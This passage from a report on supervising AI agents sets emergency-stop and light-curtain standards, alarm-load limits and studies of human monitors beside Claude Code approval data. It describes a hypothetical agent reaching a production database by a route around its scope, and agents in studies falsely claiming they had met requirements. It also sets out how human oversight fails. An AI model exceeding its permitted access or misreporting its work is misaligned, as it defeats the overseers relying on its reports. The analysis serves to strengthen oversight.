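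An emergency stop must also override every other function in every mode. So an agent's stop command shouldn't wait behind queued messages, an open approval request or a software update.

Machine designers treat the emergency stop as a backup to guards and other means of keeping people away from the hazard. Motor Control Warehouse's *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems*, a supplier's guide, calls it a "complementary protective measure". A security firm that relies on its kill switch to make an agent with too many permissions acceptable is using a backup as the main protection.

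### Turning a distance into a stopping time

The clearest derivation of a time limit comes from ISO 13855, a standard for placing the devices that protect people from machines. One such device is a light curtain, a row of beams in front of a machine that triggers a stop when a hand interrupts them. The curtain has to be far enough away for the machine to stop before the hand arrives. The 2010 edition gave the minimum distance as:

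*S = K × T + C*

S is the distance from the curtain to the hazard, and K is the speed of approach. T is the total time from when the beam is interrupted to when the dangerous movement stops. C allows for how far a hand can reach before the curtain detects it.

The standard sets K at 2,000 millimetres a second for hands and arms, or 1,600 for a person walking, according to Motion and Mechatronics. For a curtain that detects objects of up to 40 mm, *Light Curtain Installation and Safety Distance (Minimum Distance)*, by the sensor maker Keyence, gives C as 8 × (d − 14), where d is the size in millimetres of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects.

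Suppose a press takes 0.18 seconds to stop, and its curtain takes 0.02 seconds to respond and detects objects of 25 mm. Then:

S = 2,000 × 0.20 + 8 × (25 − 14) = 400 + 88 = 488 mm

If brake wear adds a tenth of a second, the required distance S rises to 688 mm. Because this exceeds 500 mm, the designer may recalculate under the standard using the walking speed of 1,600 mm/s, provided the result is at least 500 mm. The new distance is 1,600 × 0.30 + 88 = 568 mm, so the curtain at 488 mm is now 80 mm too close.

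The formula also gives the maximum time allowed for a fixed distance. If the factory has room for only 400 mm, T can be at most (400 − 88) / 2,000 = 0.156 seconds. After subtracting the curtain's 0.02 seconds, the press must stop within 0.136 seconds. If it can't, the factory needs a better brake or a solid guard.

*BS EN ISO 13855:2024*, the British edition of the current standard, replaces the 2010 text. According to IBF Solutions, the formula is now S = K × T + DDS + Z. The trade publication Controls, Drives & Automation explains that DDS replaces C and accounts for reaching over, through and under the detection zone. Z is an extra margin for the particular application. Pilz, which makes safety equipment, lists measurement uncertainty and weakening brakes as examples of what Z covers in *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*. In the first example, DDS might still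 be 88 mm, and any Z would be added to the 488 mm.

The calculation is similar to the one for an agent's actions before a stop. The distance corresponds to the number of further actions the client can tolerate, and the speed of approach to the agent's rate. C in the older formula corresponds to the actions that pass before a detector can recognise the problem, which the simpler agent calculation leaves out. With a fast display and an alert, the shop's operator stopped agent 6 after 44 further reads, within the limit of 50. If the alert needs ten more reads to recognise the pattern, the design fails because the total of 54 exceeds that limit.

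A firm copying the method has to deal with two differences. First, T in the machine formula doesn't include human reaction time because the light curtain stops the press by itself, so the method fits an automatic halt much better than a button. Second, K comes from measurements of human bodies, which won't get faster. An agent's speed has no such limit, so the firm has to set one with a rate cap that the agent can't change.

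The curtain also protects people only if they pass through it. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS 16815 : 2019* (2019), which reproduces the 2010 edition, tells designers to consider whether someone could reach the hazard undetected or already be standing between the curtain and the machine. Agent 6's route to the production database through web server 12 is like a path around the curtain, and reducing T does not block it.

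### Remote towers and lost control links

Air traffic controllers in a remote tower watch an airport through cameras instead of a window, sometimes from another city, so the display delay has to be limited. ED-240A, a technical standard from the European aviation equipment body EUROCAE, allows up to one second between an event at the airport and its appearance on the screen. An airliner landing at 140 knots travels about 72 metres in that time.

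A one-second delay is tolerable in a control tower partly because aircraft move predictably. A controller who sees an aircraft 72 metres behind its true position still knows roughly where it is and where it is going. An agent's activity is much harder to infer from what it was doing a second ago, since it may have moved from reading a web page to running a script. One second is a sensible target for the shop's display, but its operator will know less about what the agent is doing now than a controller knows about an aircraft.

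A remotely piloted aircraft keeps flying when its operator loses contact with it, and it can't simply stop in midair. In 2013, US Federal Aviation Administration guidance on approving unmanned aircraft required a means of automatic recovery after a lost link, to keep the flight predictable. The aircraft might fly to a planned point, circle while the pilot tries to reconnect, and then land or end the flight at a chosen place. It can also transmit code 7400, which signals a lost link to air traffic controllers.

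Unlike an aircraft, an agent can usually pause. But a pause may leave a test account open on a client's machine, and nobody can send a clean-up command over a broken connection. The security firm should write the lost-link procedure before the test begins. After 30 seconds without contact, for example, the harness could stop all attacks, delete the accounts on its list, close its sessions and send the shop a message by another route. Ordinary software should carry out these steps, because the aviation procedure works by being predictable, and a language model asked to improvise would not be.

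### How many alarms one person can handle

Chemical plants and refineries have the most experience with operators who receive too many warnings. The usual figures come from EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of industrial equipment users, and ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation. EEMUA 191 rates a long-term average of less than one alarm every ten minutes per operator as very likely to be acceptable, and more than one a minute as very likely to be unacceptable. The averages in ISA-18.2 are similar, with about six alarms an hour acceptable and twelve the most an operator can manage. The standard treats more than ten alarms in ten minutes as a flood.

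These rates are low because each alarm takes work to handle. Under ISA-18.2, an alarm signals an abnormal condition that requires a timely response, so a message that needs no response should go in a log instead. The operator has to read each alarm, work out the cause, act and check that the action worked, all while running the rest of the plant.

The 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, is the standard example of alarm overload. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every two to three seconds. Nobody can diagnose a fault at that pace, and the important alarms looked much like the rest.

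At one alarm every ten minutes, the shop's operator can handle 48 in an eight-hour night. Split among nine agents, that is about one alarm per agent every 90 minutes. Approval requests also take the operator's attention. If one action in a thousand needs consent, a single agent makes 58 requests a night, which exceeds the operator's limit of 48 even with no alarms. If one action in a hundred needs consent, the requests alone reach the range that EEMUA 191 rates as very likely unacceptable.

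Even these figures may be too high for people supervising agents. A plant operator often has a written response for each alarm and years of experience with the same equipment, while the shop's operator may have to read a trace from a network they first saw that evening. The alarm guidance is best used as an upper limit, and a firm that exceeds it needs fewer agents per operator or better filtering.

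### What is harder to know about an agent

A press is dangerous in one place and in a known way, and an engineer can measure how long it takes to stop. ISO 13855 uses the highest of ten measurements, which is reasonable for a brake because each stop is nearly the same physical event. Ten trials tell an engineer less about an agent. If a stop command fails once in a hundred attempts, ten trials will miss the fault about 90% of the time. During a real incident, the agent may also be doing something the trials didn't cover, such as waiting for a slow database or running several sub-agents.

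A measured stop time can also become outdated without any visible wear. ESMA counts retraining a machine-learning component as a change that may require new tests, and warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change. The vendor of a hosted agent may replace the underlying model between two tests for the same client. The network block's stop latency would probably stay the same, but the agent's speed, how often it starts background scripts and how it responds to a request to finish could all change.

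The 2024 edition of ISO 13855 added a separation distance for mobile machines when the direction from which a person will approach is unknown. A calculation of this distance can still use limits on how fast people and machines move. For an agent, the corresponding limits are those the firm imposes: a rate cap, a maximum number of records per night, a time limit on queries and a network filter on every route out. With these limits, the firm can calculate a worst case without predicting the agent's next action.

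The worst case is only a count of actions or records, not a measure of the harm they cause. A hand in a press has an obvious consequence, but one altered record may do nothing or may stop every payment a shop takes, depending on which other systems read it.

Trading is the closest comparison because a faulty algorithm also affects other firms' systems in ways its owner can't foresee. But trading firms can express much of their own risk in money. The EU regulation requires them to be able to calculate their outstanding exposure in real time, which lets a single limit cover thousands of different orders. The shop can't add leaked records, crashed servers and unlawful access to somebody else's machine into one reliable total, so it needs a separate limit for each, including a limit of zero for unlawful access.

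## Experiments with people who supervise automated systems and AI agents

The shop example used invented figures for how long the operator took to notice the leak (20 seconds) and to decide that the records were real (10 more). Researchers have measured how people watch radar screens, cars and robots, and some of that work is decades old. Experiments with people supervising AI agents are mostly from 2025 and 2026, and most are small.

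### How long a person can keep watching

In the classic 1948 experiment on monitoring for long periods, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial in equal steps, one a second, for two hours. On rare occasions the pointer jumped twice as far, and the watcher had to press a key. People missed about one of these jumps in six during the first half hour and more than one in four in each half hour after that.

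Most of the loss came early, so swapping operators every two hours would not prevent it. At 02:14, the shop's operator has been on duty for more than four hours. Mackworth's percentages don't transfer directly, though, because an agent's trace is more interesting than a pointer and much harder to read.

Later researchers disagreed about the cause. Some think attention runs down with use, while others think people learn how rare the events are and start to demand stronger evidence before they react. Rarity does matter in visual search. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to find tools in pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Supervisors are therefore more likely to miss an agent's misbehavior when it happens once a month than when it happens every hour.

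### How fast people react to a warning

Research on automated cars gives the best figures for reaction time. In 2019, Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies in which drivers had to take back control from the car. Drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average, but averages from individual experiments ranged from under 1 second to almost 20.

Drivers took longer to take over if they were holding a phone or doing something else that needed their eyes. They were faster when the situation was urgent, when the warning made a sound or a vibration, and when they had already done one takeover in the same experiment. Takeover times also varied more between drivers when the average was longer, which is another reason to set time limits by a high percentile.

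An operator will probably respond more slowly than a driver, because a driver who looks up can recognise the danger at once, while an operator has to read text and work out what it means. Measured takeover times also usually end when the driver touches the wheel or pedals, and the car may not be safe by then. The findings on warnings are easier to apply to operators. An alert that makes a sound should work better than one that only changes colour on the screen, and an operator who has practised stopping an agent should be quicker in a real incident.

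### How many agents one person can follow

In 2003, Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich of Brigham Young University proposed a formula for the number of robots that one person can manage, which they called fan-out:

*fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1*

Neglect time is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator must then spend on it to restore its performance. The operator can attend to other robots while one works alone, so the number of robots one operator can manage is neglect time divided by interaction time, plus 1 for the robot working alone.

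Suppose the shop's operator spends 10 seconds on each of nine agents in turn. Each agent must then be safe to ignore for 80 seconds, because 80/10 + 1 = 9. At 2 actions a second, an agent takes 160 actions in that time. If the shop can tolerate only 50, the neglect time is at most 25 seconds, and display and stop delays shorten it further. Even with the full 25 seconds, fan-out drops to 25/10 + 1 = 3.5, or three agents. If the operator also needs 5 seconds to recall what each agent was doing, fan-out drops to 25/15 + 1 = 2.7, or two agents.

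The formula tends to overestimate how many robots one person can supervise because it leaves out the time a robot spends waiting for help. In 2008, Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell added waiting times to a simulation of one controller supervising several drones. The predicted number of drones the controller could handle fell by up to 67%, mainly because controllers did not realise that a drone needed them.

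More recent field evidence seems to contradict such small numbers. Julie Adams and colleagues reported in 2023 that one person had supervised more than 100 ground and air robots in US military exercises. The person's estimated workload exceeded the overload threshold at times, but only for minutes. However, the person gave instructions to groups of robots and did not check each robot's actions. One person at a firm could supervise 100 agents this way too, provided that software enforced each agent's scope.

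This suggests an easier way to raise fan-out than training the operator. If the harness automatically pauses an agent after 50 unreviewed actions, the operator can ignore the agent for as long as necessary without it exceeding the shop's limit, though paused agents will sit idle.

### Reading the record of what an agent did

An operator who has not been watching an agent has to catch up from its trace. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people do this with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser. Its display shows the plan, screenshots, every action and summaries of groups of actions.

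In the first of three studies, 12 employees of a large technology company each had an agent run three tasks at once and could step in at any time. Even with their help, the agent made errors in 1 of 9 completed pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe searches, and 10 of 12 attempts to calculate a family's savings from annual aquarium passes. Many of the errors were small. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three people noticed. It also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State. Two people noticed this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

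In the failed pizza order, the log listed three items in the cart but the browser showed two, and the participant believed the log. The shop's operator could make the same mistake if the dashboard showed only the agent's account of its actions.

Participants also found the display long and repetitive. For the second study, the researchers designed three shorter displays and asked 12 people, eight of them from the first study, to judge whether finished answers were correct:

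| Display | Wrong answers caught | All answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 57% | 391 s |
| Written summary with links to evidence | 52% | 63% | 390 s |
| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 77% | 525 s |

Participants did best with the checklist but also took longest. Each display came with its own tasks, so some of the difference may come from the tasks. The participants' reasons are more informative than the percentages. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable, and the flowchart showed little except the process. For agent 6, "fill in form, read reply, record finding" looks reasonable whether the reply contains test data or a customer's address.

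The third study combined the checklist with the full trace. Clicking a requirement took the reader to the highlighted passage and screenshot that supported it. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the original one, and half the answers were wrong. Participants took an average of 230 seconds to correctly reject a wrong answer with the new display and 271 with the original. Accuracy rose only slightly, from 73% to 77%, a difference of 2 judgements out of 48.

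When people accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident in it with the new display, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 with the old one. The effect is large (0.85 standard deviations), but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.01 to 1.88, so the true effect could be close to zero. The confidence interval for the time saved includes zero.

The researchers wrote the checklists by hand and based them on the agent's own claims, so readers saw a green tick even when the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the ticks added to the false confidence. A dashboard has the same problem if it marks an agent "in scope" because the agent reports that it is.

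### Finding a detail quickly

A better layout can help people find information faster, even if it doesn't improve their judgement. In *AgentGUI* (2026), Zhao, Sohn and colleagues compared their own display, which separates an agent's reasoning, tool use, files and timing, with the standard dashboard of Hermes, an open-source agent. Eight people answered questions about finished runs, such as how the agent had spent its time or which files it had produced. They took 90 seconds per question with the new display and 145 seconds with the Hermes dashboard, a 38% reduction (p = 0.023).

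The p-value is how often chance alone would produce a difference at least this large. If the display made no difference, each person's saving could as easily have been a loss, which gives 2^8 = 256 equally likely patterns of gains and losses. A p-value of 0.023 means that 6 of those patterns are at least as extreme as the observed one. For questions about timing, the p-value was 0.008, or 2 in 256. That is the lowest value a two-sided test can give with eight people, so all eight must have been faster with the display.

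Accuracy rose from 80% to 93% (p = 0.031), though part of the increase is due to one person who scored 50% on the old dashboard. Participants also reported less effort and frustration.

The participants had been given a question, so they knew what to look for. An operator at 03:20 has to notice without prompting that something in the trace needs investigating. The result is more relevant after an alert, when the operator has to find out which machine agent 6 contacted and when. Even with the better display, a lookup took 90 seconds, so it would be wise to pause the agent first.

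AgentGUI also lets a person interrupt and redirect an agent, but Zhao and colleagues did not test this with people and list live steering as future work.

### When more reasoning makes people worse

Many displays include the language model's written reasoning, on the theory that people can then check it. *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on this point, with 559 participants, though it didn't involve an agent. Each participant used a language model to help solve ten problems in the style of a law school admission test. One group saw only the model's answer, another also saw a summary of its reasoning, and a third saw the full reasoning first and had to press a button to see the answer.

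| What participants saw | Correct out of 10 | Their own estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.18 | 7.92 | 1.74 |
| Summary and answer | 6.11 | 8.07 | 1.96 |
| Full reasoning, then answer | 5.46 | 7.91 | 2.44 |

The summary didn't help people solve the problems, but they trusted the system more when they had it. Seeing the full reasoning made them worse at solving the problems, and they didn't notice, since everyone thought they had got about 8 right.

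The full-reasoning group also used a different model, because the other groups' model doesn't show its complete reasoning. The researchers chose problems on which both models scored 5 out of 10, but one model's explanations may still have been more misleading. The button that hid the answer was another difference. So the experiment gives good evidence against that particular arrangement but weaker evidence against long reasoning in general.

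Other studies also found that long reasoning is hard on readers. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people rated a model's verbose reasoning the hardest to understand and the most mentally demanding of several kinds, and found summaries easier. Several software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they skip such text or give up on it.

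A sensible dashboard shows a short overview with the full record one click away, though the evidence for this arrangement is mostly about speed and preference. Participants in the Microsoft studies also asked to see what had changed whenever the agent revised its plan. None of these experiments tested highlighted changes separately, but they seem an obvious feature for an operator who looks at each agent once every 90 seconds.

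### Checking without finding the fault

People can check a lot and still miss the problem. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, with an agent that wrote the code. The code was correct in a third of the tasks, had an obvious fault that made the supplied tests fail in another third, and had a silent fault that the tests did not catch in the rest. The researchers warned everyone in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions.

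Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent faults. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

| Stage reached | Attempts, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the compulsory tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault | 30 |
| Corrected it | 26 |

(The other two corrections came from people who did not follow this route.)

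In one task, the agent's code added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't reveal the error, and asking the agent to check its own work might not either. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should be zero. The marked request tests the shop's scope filter in the same way, since its result would be different if the filter had failed.

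In 34 of the 43 tasks where people missed the silent fault, they rated their confidence at the end as 4 or 5 out of 5. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent faults and advanced programmers 57%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The fix rate varied even more between tasks, from 8% to 75%, so the overall rate of 39% is weak evidence of how often people would miss faults elsewhere.

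Trusting the tests seems common outside the laboratory too. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that some treat test results as guarantees that the code is correct.

A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came directly after an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 attempts came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If it holds, an operator who dealt with an alarm at 01:00 may be no more alert at 03:20 than one who didn't.

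The benefits of feedback may last longer. After participants saw how their first three solutions had done and started the next three, their success with silent faults rose from 28% to 51%, while their confidence hardly changed. Practice could explain some of the improvement.

The study also suggests that counting clicks or keystrokes may be a poor way to measure attention. People spent 62% of the time without typing in tasks where they found the silent fault, compared with 43% in tasks where they missed it. They were probably reading and thinking. An alertness monitor that warned the shop's operator after a minute without a keystroke would interrupt this work.

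### Watching an agent as it acts

Some experiments come closer to live supervision. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 22 people to complete tasks on web pages with manipulative designs, such as a preselected harmful option. Each person did eight tasks alone and supervised an OpenAI web agent on eight others by watching recorded video. Participants could pause the video, let it play to signal approval of the agent's actions, or skip the task to object.

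The table gives the share of people who avoided the manipulation, for some of the 16 designs:

| Manipulation | Working alone | Supervising the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful option already selected | 33% | 80% |
| Trick question | 46% | 82% |
| Forced disclosure of information | 25% | 50% |
| Important information buried | 20% | 33% |
| Claims that other people approve | 100% | 91% |
| Forced registration | 40% | 25% |

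Supervised agents did better than people alone on ten designs and worse on two. On the other four, everybody avoided the manipulation in both conditions. Tang and colleagues report an improvement on 14 of 16, which must include these four ties. On average, only 11 people saw each design in each condition, so one person's choice changes the result for a design by about 9 percentage points, and the two declines could easily be chance.

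Much of the benefit came from caution. People often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. Ending the task counts as avoiding the manipulation even if the person never noticed it. Stopping at a surprise is sensible when a purchase is at stake, but an operator who did so at every surprise in a penetration test would never finish it, because surprising behaviour is part of an attack.

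Supervisors also saw less of the page. They reported no manipulation in 66% of tasks, compared with 59% when working alone, and several said they had looked only at the item the agent chose. Eight people said they switched between the agent's written plan and its actions on screen, and often missed actions because the page changed too quickly. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice. On the shop's dashboard, an operator following agent 6 through web server 12 might similarly miss a script that the agent had started elsewhere. An alert for new processes would help because it does not depend on where the operator is looking.

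Watching an agent is even harder when each step takes a minute or two. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 people who use agents daily. Ten of them often watch the agent for errors, but most found its trace hard to follow, and one regularly missed the end of a run while watching for it. The paper also cites an older guideline that people stay in the flow of a task through delays of up to about 1 second and lose attention after about 10 seconds.

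In one experiment, 16 people built small web tools or made videos with an agent, once with the ordinary display and once with a side panel called Sidecar. The panel listed decisions the agent had made without instruction, suggested ideas to explore, and answered questions, but could not change the agent's work. The typical wait was a little over 70 seconds in both conditions. People spent 35% of the waiting time away from the agent's tab with the ordinary display and 13% with Sidecar.

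They also reported feeling more involved in the agent's work. Six participants discovered unwanted decisions while the agent was still running, and one of them interrupted it. Previously, they might have noticed such a decision only in the finished product. Like the checklist in the Microsoft studies, the panel shows the agent's assumptions, and it shows them early enough for users to act on them. The shop's operator would benefit from a line such as "Agent 6 is treating the records from server 12 as test data".

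But median ratings of mental demand doubled, from 2.5 to 5 out of 7, and some people felt that new suggestions arrived before they had dealt with the last ones. Many paid more attention to the panel than to the code. That would be dangerous if the panel missed something, and the experiment didn't use planted errors to test whether people would catch them. Each task lasted only about 15 minutes, and five participants said that novelty was part of their interest. Pu and colleagues suggest a trial over days or weeks, which would be a fairer test of a tool for night shifts.

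### Setting the rules beforehand

An organisation can reduce the need for quick reactions by deciding in advance what an agent may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested three ways of controlling a simulated assistant on 113 people who had no software background. One group approved each action, another had a model review actions automatically, and the third wrote standing rules that set "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Everyone supervised the same 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

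The standing rules gave the weakest protection. People who used them blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach than people who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32) and 14.5 points less than the automatic reviewer (3 to 26). They saw fewer prompts, about 11 instead of 18, but did not reliably save time once setup time was counted.

People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which meant they had to decide later, and then they often said yes. People approved 133 of the 148 harmful or unrequested actions that went through.

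Even the better methods seem to have performed poorly. At four rules per person, 140 rules implies a group of 35 people, who together faced 245 cases of overreach and let 60% through. Approving each action did about 20 percentage points better, so that group still let through roughly 40%. An approval gate guarantees that an action waits for a decision, but these participants often approved actions they should have blocked.

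The three designs differed in several ways at once, and Yan compares them only as wholes. The participants were amateurs with nothing at stake. A professional who knows the shop's contract should do better, especially with a firm "never" rule for the production database, because that rule needs no judgement at 03:20.

### The experiment that nobody has run

No published experiment appears to have tested how the delay before an AI agent's action appears on screen, or the type of stop control, affects how much the agent does before it stops. Yan's comparison of permission designs comes closest, but in that study the agent's actions waited for a decision.

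Older research on remote control did vary the delay. In the 1960s, William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan had people operate a mechanical hand whose response they saw late. People adapted by making a small movement, waiting to see the result, and then moving again. An operator can't adapt in that way to an agent, because the agent keeps moving while the operator waits. (Ferrell and Sheridan's strategy would fit an agent that paused after every few steps.)

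Legal writing has a similar gap. *The Law of Stop* (2026) argues that scholarship on human oversight has focused on the supervisor's role and neglected the design of the mechanism that interrupts the machine. Technical papers sometimes test the mechanism without a human supervisor. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), the override system blocked every unapproved high-risk request to a robot, but a random number generator supplied the approvals, so the experiment did not test whether a person would make good approval decisions.

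The existing studies measure whether people find errors, how long they take and how they feel. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends measuring the quality of the intervention and the recovery in addition to detection, time and mental load. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) defines measures of how often users take over from an agent and at what point in its run. Such measures would be useful, but a takeover at step 40 of 50 could be early or late, depending on when the harm occurred. In practice, people sometimes can't intervene in time. Of 695 agent failures, *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classed 60 as leaving no meaningful chance to intervene and 42 as failed stops or handovers.

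Faults are also more common in these experiments than in real work. Half the answers in the last Microsoft study were wrong, two-thirds of the programming tasks started with a fault, and every web page in the study of manipulative designs was manipulative. If people miss more problems when they are rare, as they did in the search for tools, a professional who sees one incident in a hundred nights may do worse than these volunteers. Training and responsibility make professionals more likely to catch problems, but nobody has measured which effect is larger.

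A direct test would have working penetration testers supervise a simulated run for several hours, with a display delay of 1, 5 or 15 seconds and a single forbidden action planted late in the shift. Researchers would count how many more actions reached a client machine after the forbidden one. The test would need far more people than most of the studies so far. Suppose a better stop control raised the share of operators who stop the agent in time from 60% to 80%. With one incident per person, researchers would need about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement at the usual 5% significance level.

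## What usage records and product surveys show about supervision in practice

Records from real products cover far more people than the experiments do, but they show what users clicked, not whether anyone was paying attention. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is the most detailed account. It draws on millions of exchanges, some from Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and the rest from agents that other businesses run on its models.

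### Approvals and interruptions in Claude Code

Anthropic collected this data in late 2025 and early 2026, when Claude Code asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about 10 sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to letting the agent run and stepping in when needed, and that the interruptions indicate "some form of active monitoring".

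That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because interruptions would rise as people switched modes even if nobody became more watchful. Someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one at the prompt and seldom needs to interrupt. If users at every level of experience interrupted 1% of turns when they approved each step and 21% when they didn't, moving from 20% to 40% automatic approval would raise the overall rate from 5% to 9%, which is the entire increase. These two rates are invented to fit, and the calculation treats sessions and turns as interchangeable, but ruling out this explanation would require separate interruption rates for each mode. From the start, people who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from those who gave up after ten.

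Most interruptions seem to be about getting the work right. Anthropic had its model sort 500,000 of them by cause. In 32% of cases the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Less often, users had already got enough help (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their minds about the task (5%). None of these categories is specifically for dangerous or forbidden actions, though some of the corrections may have involved them. Programmers apparently interrupt mainly to redirect the agent, which at least gives them regular practice with the control. Drivers in the takeover experiments benefited from such practice.

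The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, short enough to watch from start to finish. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled. A person who starts 50 turns a day would have a turn that long about once every 20 working days. At the shop agent's 2 actions a second, a 45-minute turn would contain 5,400 actions. The logs record that nobody intervened during that time, but not whether the user was watching.

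Human involvement also falls as the work gets harder. Among the agents that other businesses run, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones, such as finding unknown security flaws. Both figures are upper limits, because Anthropic's classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. The drop is unsurprising given how quickly approval requests pile up, but it means that work like the shop's penetration test gets less supervision than a one-line edit.

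Only 0.8% of the actions in Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool calls looked irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions. Some of them may have been simulations, since Anthropic couldn't always tell a test from real use.

### Two explanations for a 97% approval rate

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, had earlier cited an Anthropic figure of 93%. If the two figures are comparable, refusals fell from 7% to 3%.

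One explanation is inattention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who click "approve" all day stop looking closely at what they approve. The company's August figures fit this. Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed but only 3% of individual permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. In a separate test, 1,053 paid testers refused only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 prompts.

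The other explanation is reasonable trust, since most prompts are for harmless commands that a careful reviewer should approve. The rejected plans are weaker evidence of inattention than they seem, because a person may reject a safe plan to get a different design. Some users also adjust their supervision to the stakes. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when he needs to, but goes back to reviewing each step when the agent's work will reach other teams. This is only one example, from a customer Anthropic chose to feature.

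The approval rate alone can't distinguish attentive users from inattentive ones. Suppose 10 of 1,000 prompts are harmful, and two users each approve 97% of the prompts. The attentive user refuses all 10 harmful prompts, along with 20 harmless ones that would waste time. The inattentive user refuses 30 at random, which catches 0.3 of the harmful ones on average.

To tell them apart, a company would have to grade the prompts independently and publish separate approval rates for harmful and harmless ones. It would also help to publish how long people take to click after a prompt appears, especially for long commands, which nobody can read in half a second. For people who approve automatically, the useful measure is how many actions the agent takes between its first wrong action and the interruption. Leaving out runs that nobody interrupted would make supervisors look faster than they are.

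Anthropic has published something close to this for outcomes. It had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in "auto mode", where software reviews each action. But users choose their mode, and if they save manual approval for risky work, as the engineer does, manual approval will look worse than it is. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions. If the system flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of automatic ones, the rates across all sessions would be 0.063% and 0.072%, and auto mode would have no advantage.

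Anthropic emphasized users' active monitoring in February and their reflexive clicking in August. Both accounts can be true because they concern different controls. But the August post also announced that software would replace the human approver by default, which gave the company a reason to emphasize how poorly people do the job. Comparable figures from other developers seem to be scarce, so most of the evidence comes from one company's reports on its own product.

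The older approval data is also going out of date because, since 14 August, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have started in auto mode. If auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. In the test with planted commands, auto mode blocked 89% of them. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that this is better than constant confirmation prompts but points out that the other 11% would have gone through. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

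In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let at least some shell commands run without a prompt. Some of these rules allowed every command. Far more allowed any script in a language such as Python, which sounds narrower but in practice permits almost anything, since a script can issue other commands. A dashboard that reads "Permitted: Python" would therefore mislead the operator about the agent's limits.

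### How many products document a way to watch and stop

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025, chosen from 95 candidates. Each had to work with little oversight, chain at least three tool calls, change things in its environment and cope with vague instructions. It also needed a large public following, a developer worth at least $1 billion, or a developer that belonged to one of several industry safety groups. It had to be publicly available, usable without programming skill and suitable for general work. The general-work requirement excludes specialised penetration-testing agents, so the Index describes the wider market that the shop's firm buys from, not the firm's direct competitors.

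| What the public documentation shows | Products out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Autonomous operation, with no documented way to stop it | 4 |
| Detailed record of actions, with the model's reasoning | 10 |
| Summary of the reasoning, without a detailed record of tool use | 6 |
| No usage monitoring, or only a notice at the usage limit | 12 |
| A "watch mode" for following critical actions live | 5 |
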